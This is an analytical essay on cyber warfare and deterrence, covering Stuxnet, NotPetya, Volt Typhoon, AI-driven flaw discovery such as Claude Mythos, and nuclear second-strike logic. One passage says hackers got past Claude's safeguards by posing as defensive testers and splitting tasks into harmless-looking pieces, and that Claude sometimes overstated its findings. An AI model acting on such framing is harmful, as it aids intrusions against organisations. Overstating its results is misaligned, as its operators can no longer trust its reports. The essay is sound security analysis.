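In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay argues that only a strong state could have managed an operation as complex as Stuxnet, and that it gained only a marginal advantage over a weaker one. Many others took Stuxnet as proof that the internet would let weak states threaten strong ones. Lindsay also argues that cyber operations appeal most when deterrence is working, which fits this case, since Washington was drawn to sabotage mainly because open war was unattractive. However, one operation is weak evidence for a general rule. In 2012 Iranian hackers used a far cruder program to wipe about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but the oil kept flowing, so Lindsay's point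 about weak states holds up fairly well.

### NotPetya and the stolen NSA tool

The NotPetya malware reached businesses across Ukraine on 27 June 2017 through a routine update to popular tax software. It demanded a ransom, but paying was useless because it had scrambled the data beyond recovery. The White House later called the attack part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine, according to DW.

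The security firm ESET estimated that about 80 percent of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The rest hit companies whose networks were connected to an infected Ukrainian office. Fortune (2018) reported that the shipping company Maersk spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of PCs and servers. Maersk could rebuild its network as fast as it did only because a power cut in Ghana had taken one server offline before NotPetya could reach it, preserving the company's only intact copy of essential data. White House officials later estimated the worldwide cost at about $10 billion.

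NotPetya spread so fast partly because it used EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built to exploit a flaw in Windows. The NSA had reportedly used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. When the agency learned that someone had stolen EternalBlue, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose identity is still not publicly known, put the tool online. North Korean hackers used it in May for WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted hospitals across England, and in June the Russians built it into NotPetya.

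Microsoft's president compared the theft of EternalBlue to the theft of some Tomahawk missiles. It was worse in one way, because anyone could copy EternalBlue. A patch had been available for three months when NotPetya appeared, but many networks hadn't installed it. NotPetya could also spread to patched computers using passwords it had collected from other machines.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group backed by the Chinese state. The group has been breaking into American infrastructure since at least mid-2021, including on Guam, a Pacific island with bases that the United States would need in a war over Taiwan. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) recounts that in May 2023 Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis.

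By February 2024 the American agencies had "high confidence" that the hackers were positioning themselves for sabotage. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), their joint advisory published by CISA, the US agency for civilian cyber defence, bases this judgement on the hackers' targets and behaviour. The victims, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water, were odd targets for spies. The hackers took little except passwords and information about the networks, and later returned to check that the passwords still worked. They had kept access to some networks for at least five years. In one confirmed case they had reached a system that controls physical equipment and could have moved to a second.

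The FBI broke up one of Volt Typhoon's networks of hijacked routers in early 2024. The group then relied more on another method, which researchers at the telecoms company Lumen call Silent Train. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the hackers assemble a chain of hijacked devices in under two minutes, use it for about four hours and then take it apart. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims. According to sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the affected organisations also include Energy Department facilities and utilities.

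Volt Typhoon has not been publicly reported to have shut anything down. It may not be able to do so everywhere it has access, because getting into a water company's office computers does not by itself give control of its pumps. Beijing denies involvement, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as an indirect admission and a warning.

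### The cybersecurity dilemma

Even if China had been inside those networks only to find out what American hackers were planning, the intrusions would still have alarmed Washington. Ben Buchanan, a scholar who later advised the Biden White House on AI, called this problem the cybersecurity dilemma in a 2017 book of that name. It is the security dilemma applied to computer networks.

A state that wants the option of a cyber attack in a crisis has to break into its rival's networks early, because access takes months or years to prepare. A state with no plans to attack also has good reason to break in, since the best way to learn what a rival's hackers are doing is to be inside their computers. The victim can't easily tell which motive is behind an intrusion, so it is prudent to assume the worst and break into the rival's networks in turn.

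Some intrusions are defensive. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the NSA hacking a Chinese military hacking unit to find out what it was after in American networks. In June 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that Britain and its partners use intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations on "the adversaries' home turf" (Poireault, 2026, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns*). Horne presented this as defence, but a Russian or Chinese network administrator would have little reason to see it that way.

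Evidence about an intruder's intent is usually probabilistic. Suppose, for illustration, that of every 1,000 intruders, 100 are preparing sabotage and 900 are spying, and that 80 percent of the saboteurs but only 5 percent of the spies take no documents. An intruder who takes no documents is then one of 80 saboteurs or 45 spies, so the chance of sabotage is 64 percent. A government would have to act on those odds, and if it treated every such intruder as a saboteur, it would be wrong more than a third of the time.

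Buchanan saw little hope of easing the dilemma by distinguishing defensive moves from offensive ones, because no intrusion is as plainly defensive as a fortress. He may have overestimated how strongly governments would react to intrusions. They have generally responded with expulsions, indictments, sanctions and hacking of their own, and I know of no war that began with the discovery of an intrusion. A government that found an intruder in its nuclear command network during a crisis might react more forcefully.

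### Why nuclear concepts fit badly

A state that demonstrates a cyber weapon shows its rival what to repair, so the weapon loses value, whereas a nuclear test shows that the bomb works without making the next one less destructive. The case of EternalBlue suggests that this loss is gradual, because many owners are slow to make repairs, but it also shows that others can obtain and use the weapon. They may even be able to do so without stealing it. Symantec, a security firm, reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used NSA tools a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, possibly after studying an American attack.

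Cyber forces can't be paraded or counted like missiles either. Lumen's lead researcher said that the number of devices in Silent Train at any one moment was "effectively close to zero". A treaty limiting such a force would therefore have no stock of devices to cap.

The United States has started to publicize the results of its cyber operations. After the American raid in January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, President Trump said that Caracas had lost power "due to a certain expertise that we have". Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, calls the claim unprecedented and sees a new policy of publicity. Publicizing a result in this way keeps the method secret, but it has limited value as a threat, because a blackout in Caracas, where the grid was already decaying, is weak evidence that the United States could cause one in Shanghai.

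Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish. A ballistic missile's flight path shows where it came from, but investigators of a cyber operation have to infer its source from the attackers' tools, habits, mistakes and rented servers. Attackers can also plant false clues, as Russian hackers did when they disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics with a program that resembled North Korean work. The best evidence often comes from spying on the attacker. According to The New York Times, American officials were confident in blaming North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures partly because the NSA was already inside North Korean networks. Such spying has improved attribution, but it also worsens the cybersecurity dilemma.

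Even a firm attribution may come too late to deter much. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. VentureBeat's *White House blames Russia for NotPetya cyberattack* reported that the administration promised "international consequences" but was still reviewing its options. Sanctions followed in March, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers, who are presumably still in Russia.

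The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is probably that states use cyber weapons all the time. The NCSC handled about 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and Horne attributed three-quarters of them to hostile states or groups linked to them. In its annual review, published in November, the NCSC described Russia as the most audacious cyber threat to Britain and China as the most sophisticated and sustained. Gabbard (2026), then the US director of national intelligence, told senators in March that China and Russia were the most persistent threats, and that North Korea had probably stolen $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, some of which helps pay for its strategic weapons.

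Such assessments are much more useful for judging who is active than for judging trends. The British review counted 80 "nationally significant" incidents, down from 204 in the previous one. The count excludes undetected incidents and depends on how officials define "nationally significant", so the drop doesn't establish that hostile activity fell by 60 percent. American analysts also disagree about the size of the problem. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the American assessment understates cyber risks.

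### Is cyber war war?

Thomas Rid, a political scientist, argued in a 2012 article that cyber war had never happened and was unlikely to. He used the definition of war from Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, under which an act of war must be at least potentially violent, be a means of forcing an opponent to do something, and have a political purpose, which means that somebody eventually claims it. Rid found no cyber attack that met all three conditions. He classified the known cases as sophisticated versions of sabotage, espionage and subversion, which are all much older than computers and often serve as substitutes for violence.

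John Stone, another scholar of war, replied that force directed at things can be an act of war even if it kills nobody. The question of what counts as war also arose in an insurance dispute after NotPetya, when insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck for losses of about $1.4 billion, citing a clause that excluded "hostile or warlike" acts. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023 because the clause didn't cover a cyber attack on a company that was taking no part in a war.

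American theorists including Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think the argument about definitions overlooks how states gain from cyber operations. In their theory, called persistent engagement, the gains come mainly from accumulation. A thousand thefts of industrial secrets can shift the balance of power even if none of them alone would justify a war. Because rivals are always in each other's networks, the theorists think a state should keep disrupting its rivals' operations before they do harm, rather than threaten retaliation. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, adopted the idea in 2018.

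The strategy of disrupting hacking operations has a mixed record. In August 2026 American authorities disrupted another years-long Chinese campaign against infrastructure and federal agencies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). Disruption surely slows the hackers down. But Volt Typhoon returned after the 2024 operation with a method that is harder to disrupt, and *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi) argues that the United States still has neither adequate defences nor a credible deterrent against China. The theory behind the strategy is also hard to test, because its supporters can always say that things would have been worse without the disruption.

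The war in Ukraine provides better evidence of what cyber operations do in wartime. About an hour before the invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military relied on. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. In December 2023, another attack left about 24 million customers of Ukraine's largest mobile operator without service, many of them for days. Both attacks were serious, but neither changed the course of the war, and Russian missiles and drones have done far more damage to the Ukrainian grid than Russian hackers have.

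Lennart Maschmeyer, who studied Russian operations against Ukraine, argues convincingly that hackers want speed, a strong effect and control over the result, but improving one tends to weaken the others. Stuxnet was well controlled, but it took years to prepare and did modest damage. NotPetya did enormous damage, much of it outside Ukraine, its intended target.

Cyber operations make more difference as part of a larger attack. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American cyber and space forces moved first and disrupted Iranian communications and sensors, according to the US military. The Israelis killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with the help of a CIA tip about his location and earlier-obtained access to Iranian traffic cameras. Disruption of nearby mobile phone towers kept warnings from reaching his bodyguards. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*,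 an early analysis from a London defence institute, judges cyber capabilities critical to such operations but not decisive on their own. ICT's *Operational Integration of AI and Cyber*, from an Israeli institute, goes further and treats the attack as a definitive shift in warfare, with AI and cyber operations as core parts of the campaign.

Iran's response fits the more modest view. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* notes that Iran can't match American or Israeli conventional forces and has long relied on hackers and proxies instead. A group linked to the regime disrupted the network of Stryker, an American medical device company with 56,000 employees. The attack was costly for Stryker but did not stop the bombing.

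Rid therefore still looks right that cyber operations alone don't amount to war, but his view of them mainly as a substitute for violence looks less accurate, because they now also help armies use violence. Cyber operations are still common where there is no war. In December 2025 hackers tried to cut off part of Poland's electricity, and Britain and the EU blamed a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service. The NCSC says 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked.

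## What AI models change in cyber attack and defence

The number of skilled people available has always limited what states can do with cyber operations, even for the largest intelligence services. AI models now do a growing share of the skilled work for both attackers and defenders.

### From assistant to operator

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using OpenAI's models for routine tasks such as translating documents, fixing scripts and drafting deceptive emails. By mid-2025 Anthropic had found an intruder using its model, Claude, during attacks that people still directed closely. That September it detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on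 work in that campaign.

The group went after about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers chose the targets, and Claude then surveyed the networks, found flaws, broke in, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, so the hackers posed as a security firm doing defensive tests and split the work into tasks that each looked harmless. After that, the hackers stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges, one person could supervise about 25 intrusions at once.

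In practice the number would be lower, because the operators had to check the results. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

Some security researchers doubted the account and complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders would need to check the story or look for the same intruders. Anthropic also had to correct the pace given in an early version from thousands of requests per second to several per second. The figure of 80 to 90 percent is the company's own estimate of how the hackers divided the work, and it doesn't show whether they stole more than a human team would have.

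Using an American model was also an odd choice for Chinese spies, since it left a record of their work with a company that talks to the US government. A state with a capable model of its own could avoid that risk.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

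Mythos could also turn flaws into working attacks, which earlier models mostly couldn't. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Anthropic's previous model on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired. The older model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's protective layers, so these attacks would not necessarily take over a user's computer. Still, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete attack by morning.

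Mythos's hacking ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, although Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. Every AI developer is pursuing these improvements for commercial reasons. A company that makes its models better at coding will probably make them better at hacking too, even if it doesn't intend to.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to companies whose software much of the world depends on, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Since October, security professionals at other organisations have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access.

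OpenAI has followed a similar course. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview, under the programme described in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In September it announced that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level on OpenAI's scale of cyber risk. It planned to release Astra broadly but initially limit the strongest cyber functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

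### What outside testers found

Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing its model as powerful, so tests by others matter. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged Mythos a step up from earlier models. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, known as a cyber range, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May, as reported in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

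With only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the newer version nearly one time in five, even if the two versions were equally good. The second range gives better evidence of progress. No model had completed it before the newer Mythos did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

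In the April tests, Mythos could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. But many real networks are not well defended, and several developers' models broke into some of them during tests in 2026.

Outside security firms have checked a sample of the flaws Mythos found in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated as serious. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89 percent of 198 cases. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but the larger one suggests that the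 April figure overstated how accurately the model rates severity.

Sceptics also point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released little more than two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes. This is an argument against treating Mythos as unique, but it hardly shows that the danger was imaginary, since it means that at least two companies had such a model by the end of April.

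### China's answer

Qihoo 360, one of China's largest security companies, was already using AI to find flaws. It said publicly that AI had gone "from an auxiliary tool to the core engine of vulnerability discovery", according to a study of the company's statements by Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Benincasa thought the statements suggested an ability to find flaws similar to that of Mythos, SecurityWeek reported.

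In June, 360 presented Tulongfeng, a tool that looks for flaws automatically, and a companion tool for defence. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, described Mythos as a weapon that "cannot be held only by others", according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic had presented Mythos as a way to protect software, but it also argued in its announcement that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. Zhou's reaction fits the security dilemma, though he also had a commercial interest in promoting his company's tools.

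360 claims that Tulongfeng has found 3,432 flaws and that the Chinese government has confirmed 105 of them, about 3 percent. TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* points out that outsiders can't check either number. They can, however, check some of Anthropic's claims, because the makers of the affected software have published fixes.

Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them, so the government may know about a flaw before anyone has repaired it.

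Zhou estimates that Chinese models are 20 to 30 percent behind in basic ability, but that figure can't be converted into months. Anthropic's chief executive suggested in April that Chinese developers and open-weight models could match Mythos in 6 to 12 months, or between October 2026 and April 2027, and researchers at the security firm Wiz agreed. Open-weight models from companies such as Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are some months behind, and they are a better guide to the lag than Tulongfeng because outsiders can test them.

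A lag of six months to a year is therefore a reasonable guess for general-purpose models, but it could be shorter in hacking. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* describes how the firm, 360, pairs weaker models with security experts and specialised tools. An attacker also doesn't need to match Mythos across thousands of programs, because one useful flaw in the right program may be enough.

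### Weaknesses in cryptography

Most flaws are mistakes in a particular program, and its maker can correct them. But a weakness in a method of cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, can affect every program that uses the method, and the remedy is to replace it everywhere.

Governments and companies had already begun one such replacement, because quantum computers, if anyone builds a large enough one, will break much of today's cryptography. The US standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" methods that should resist them. In July 2026 Mythos found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing messages and software that was a candidate for a further post-quantum standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength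 of HAWK's keys, which reduces the work of breaking them by far more than half. Trying every possible 128-bit key, for example, takes about 18 billion billion times as many attempts as trying every 64-bit key. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the trade site PostQuantum.com.

Anthropic also reported progress against a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. Cryptographer Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack by running it against a weaker version of the scheme, but that checking the AES result needed experts. Green also argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing new ones anyway (reposted in Willison, 2026).

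In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, according to Digg. RSA is one of the oldest cryptographic methods still in wide use, but US standards had required federal agencies to abandon the 1024-bit size years earlier. Anthropic then published theoretical results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, judged that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than known attacks. The group recommended continuing the move to the new standards while developing alternatives based on different mathematics.

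On 2 December, American security agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though these posed no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

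On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, and NIST (2026) had also declared its confidence in those standards two days earlier. The Record reported that Britain's NCSC, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, the RSA key size now common in online finance.

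Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new methods by the first half of 2027, instead of over several years. Most organisations will take longer. A presidential order from June gives American agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. Replacing the cryptography won't protect messages that somebody has already recorded, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later.

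The decision to tell Washington before others gave American officials time to protect their networks. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, and for years it kept secret the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploits. Beijing cannot know whether the agency has used the new weaknesses, and there is no public evidence that it has. Every foreign laboratory also learned from the announcement that there is something to find, much as competitors learned from the release of o1 that a new kind of model worked. The two companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

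### A head start and a slow repair

An AI model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so its effect on the balance between them depends largely on who gets a capable model first and how quickly defenders install patches.

Suppose defenders get such a model 180 days before attackers do. They find 1,000 serious flaws at a steady rate over that period, and each flaw stays open for the same number of days after it is found, until a repair is installed. On day 180 the attackers get an equally good model and, in the worst case, immediately learn of every flaw still open. The last column below adds up the days those flaws stay open after day 180, so ten flaws open for three more days count as 30.

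| Days from finding a flaw to installing the repair | Flaws open on day 180 | Total days of exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 78 | 540 |
| 45 | 250 | 5,600 |
| 90 | 500 | 22,500 |
| 180 | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| 365 | 1,000 | 275,000 |

In this example, defenders gain more from speeding up repairs than from extending their head start over attackers by the same factor. Halving the repair time cuts the exposure to a quarter, as long as repairs take no longer than the head start. Doubling the head start, with the same flaws spread over twice the time, only halves the exposure.

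The 2026 figures suggest that repairs are the bottleneck. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws Mythos found in open-source software took two weeks to repair on average. But that average can only cover repaired flaws, and by then Anthropic knew of repairs for just 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Many of the reports were recent, and some repairs may have gone uncounted. Even so, some of the volunteers who maintain the software had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies repair their own code faster. Users of an Anthropic tool based on a publicly available model repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

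A repair also does nothing until it is installed. Browsers and phones mostly update themselves, so they may belong near the top of the table. Hospitals with old equipment, and water companies that can't easily switch off their control systems, may belong at the bottom. Replacing cryptography takes so long that it belongs below the last row.

Publishing a repair creates a danger for those who are slow to install it, because attackers can study the change to work out what was wrong. A skilled person used to need days or weeks to turn that knowledge into an attack. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos could do it alone, in one case in under a day and for less than $2,000. Attackers with such a model can therefore exploit flaws they didn't discover themselves, as long as they reach the machines before the repair is installed.

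Carlini and colleagues nevertheless expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. People worried that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, and to some extent they did, but they are now a standard part of defence. Developers can also use AI to find flaws in new code before releasing it, so that attackers never see them. This is a good argument for new software, but it is less reassuring for the old software that runs much of the world's infrastructure, some of which nobody maintains any more.

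### Whether restricted access buys useful time

The case for holding back models like Mythos is that some of the largest software makers got it first and used the head start to repair flaws. In the first month or so, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous model. Attackers can no longer use those flaws against anyone whose browser is up to date.

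Critics can reply that the head start was short, because GPT-5.5 arrived soon after, and that it went to few organisations. The first two rounds of Project Glasswing covered about 200, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Those without access had to rely on weaker models while the companies with access, including some of their competitors, strengthened their products.

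GPT-5.5's quick arrival weakens the case less than it seems to, because OpenAI, though a rival of Anthropic, isn't trying to break into hospital networks. The date that matters is when hostile groups get an equally good model without safeguards, and that will probably come later. Britain's count of nationally significant incidents shows no surge by August, but it covers only the first few months after Mythos.

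The second criticism is stronger. More than four months after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and over 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months left to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Restricted access seems to have given useful extra time to protect widely used software that updates itself, but rather little to protect everything else.

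Much of that software is the same in every country, so when an American company repairs a flaw in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it protects Chinese servers too and closes a way in that the NSA may have been using. Nuclear rivals had nothing quite like this, since American missile defences never protected Moscow. An intelligence service that loses access this way can look for new flaws with the same kind of AI model, but the easier ones will already have been fixed.

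## Deterrence by retaliation and by sabotage

Software makers can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, but nuclear planners never found a comparable defence against missiles. They came to rely on the threat of retaliation instead, and took well over a decade to work out what that threat required.

### Second-strike capability

In the early 1950s the United States kept its nuclear bombers on a fairly small number of airfields. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that then worked mainly for the Air Force, calculated that a surprise attack could destroy most of the bombers on the ground. In a 1959 article Wohlstetter concluded more generally that the part of an arsenal that would still work after an attack is what deters an enemy.

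A state has a second-strike capability only if some of its weapons survive a first strike, someone with the authority to fire them survives and can contact the crews, and the weapons can get past the enemy's defences. To reduce the risk of losing all its weapons at once, the United States divided them among missiles in hardened silos, bombers ready to take off within minutes and submarines hidden at sea.

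The enemy also has to believe that retaliation would come. It may doubt this because firing back would not save anyone already dead. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), explains that nuclear threats work despite such doubts because even a small chance of catastrophe is hard to ignore. Each side also has to believe that the other is not about to strike, or it will be tempted to fire while it still can.

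Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which both sides can retaliate in this way. A critic popularised the acronym to mock the idea. A first strike is then irrational, because the attacker would lose its own cities. Assured destruction does not require very many weapons. In 1968 McNamara's Pentagon calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill about 30 percent of the population and destroy 76 percent of industry. Another 400 would raise those figures to 39 and 77 percent.

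The United States had about 30,000 warheads at the time, and both sides kept building. Planners feared, sometimes with good reason, that a force that was safe today might be vulnerable in ten years. In 1970 the United States began fielding missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece can attack 500 silos, so the side that fires first can destroy more missiles than it uses. Planners also wanted to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible if deterrence failed, so each new Soviet silo gave them a reason to ask for more American warheads.

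Second-strike forces did not end rivalry either. Political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. This is why North Korea, with about 2 percent of China's population, no longer needs a powerful ally to deter an invasion.

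### Could AI expose hidden weapons?

AI could weaken second-strike forces by helping an attacker find them, shoot down the missiles that survive a first strike, or cut the links between leaders and crews. Some of these uses have begun. A 2023 paper from NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, described AI being used to search for mobile missile launchers, and autonomous submersibles being used to hunt for submarines. The former American arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that new sensors and data analysis might leave nuclear states unable to guarantee retaliation.

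Such weapons were never as well hidden as people assumed. Austin Long and Brendan Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the United States had considerable success tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War. But tracking many of them is not enough, because an attacker has to destroy all of them at nearly the same moment, a point stressed in the podcast interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. The table below shows an attacker's chance of destroying every launcher if it has the same, independent chance of destroying each one.

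| Launchers | 95% chance for each | 99% chance for each | 99.9% chance for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 13% | 82% |

Even effective missile defences may not protect an attacker from retaliation. Suppose the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, each surviving launcher fires one missile, and the defences stop 90 percent of the missiles. There is still a 63 percent chance that at least one warhead gets through.

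The assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others' is doubtful. An AI system that broke into a command network, or a sensor that could detect submarines anywhere in the oceans, could expose every launcher at once. A single fault in the attacker's software could also save them all. Fearon thinks nobody could reliably estimate the attack's odds of success, because it would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions.

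He also expects defenders to respond. They can add decoys, move launchers at random so that no amount of intelligence could predict their locations, or, if submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, station them in large lakes such as Baikal and Superior. They can cut command systems off from outside networks and send orders using both strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. AI's recent successes against widely used cryptography make the printed tables seem a sensible precaution, though nobody has reported that those weaknesses affect nuclear networks. Even a successful attack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

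States can get around missile defences by delivering nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American defences. A desperate state could also smuggle bombs into its rival's cities in advance. Fearon points to the drones that Ukraine smuggled deep into Russia in 2025 to attack its airfields. But those drones destroyed some of the bombers that Russia could use to deliver nuclear weapons, so the example also suggests that smuggled weapons could weaken a state's ability to retaliate.

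AI can help hide missile submarines as well as find them. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests that underwater drones could imitate the submarines' sound and movement, so an attacker could never be sure which contacts were real.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues the opposite. It predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce. A country with that advantage might build sensors and interceptors faster than its rival could build decoys. Fearon answers that factories, training and organisation take time, which gives the rival warning. This is convincing for Russia and the United States, which have many launchers of several kinds, but less so for North Korea, which has perhaps 60 warheads and would struggle to respond quickly.

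A large, varied arsenal would probably still deter attack, but Fearon acknowledges that an arms race to restore assured destruction would bring its own dangers. Bombs hidden in foreign cities, or missiles that need no contact with headquarters after launch, would preserve the ability to retaliate but make a mistake much harder to correct.

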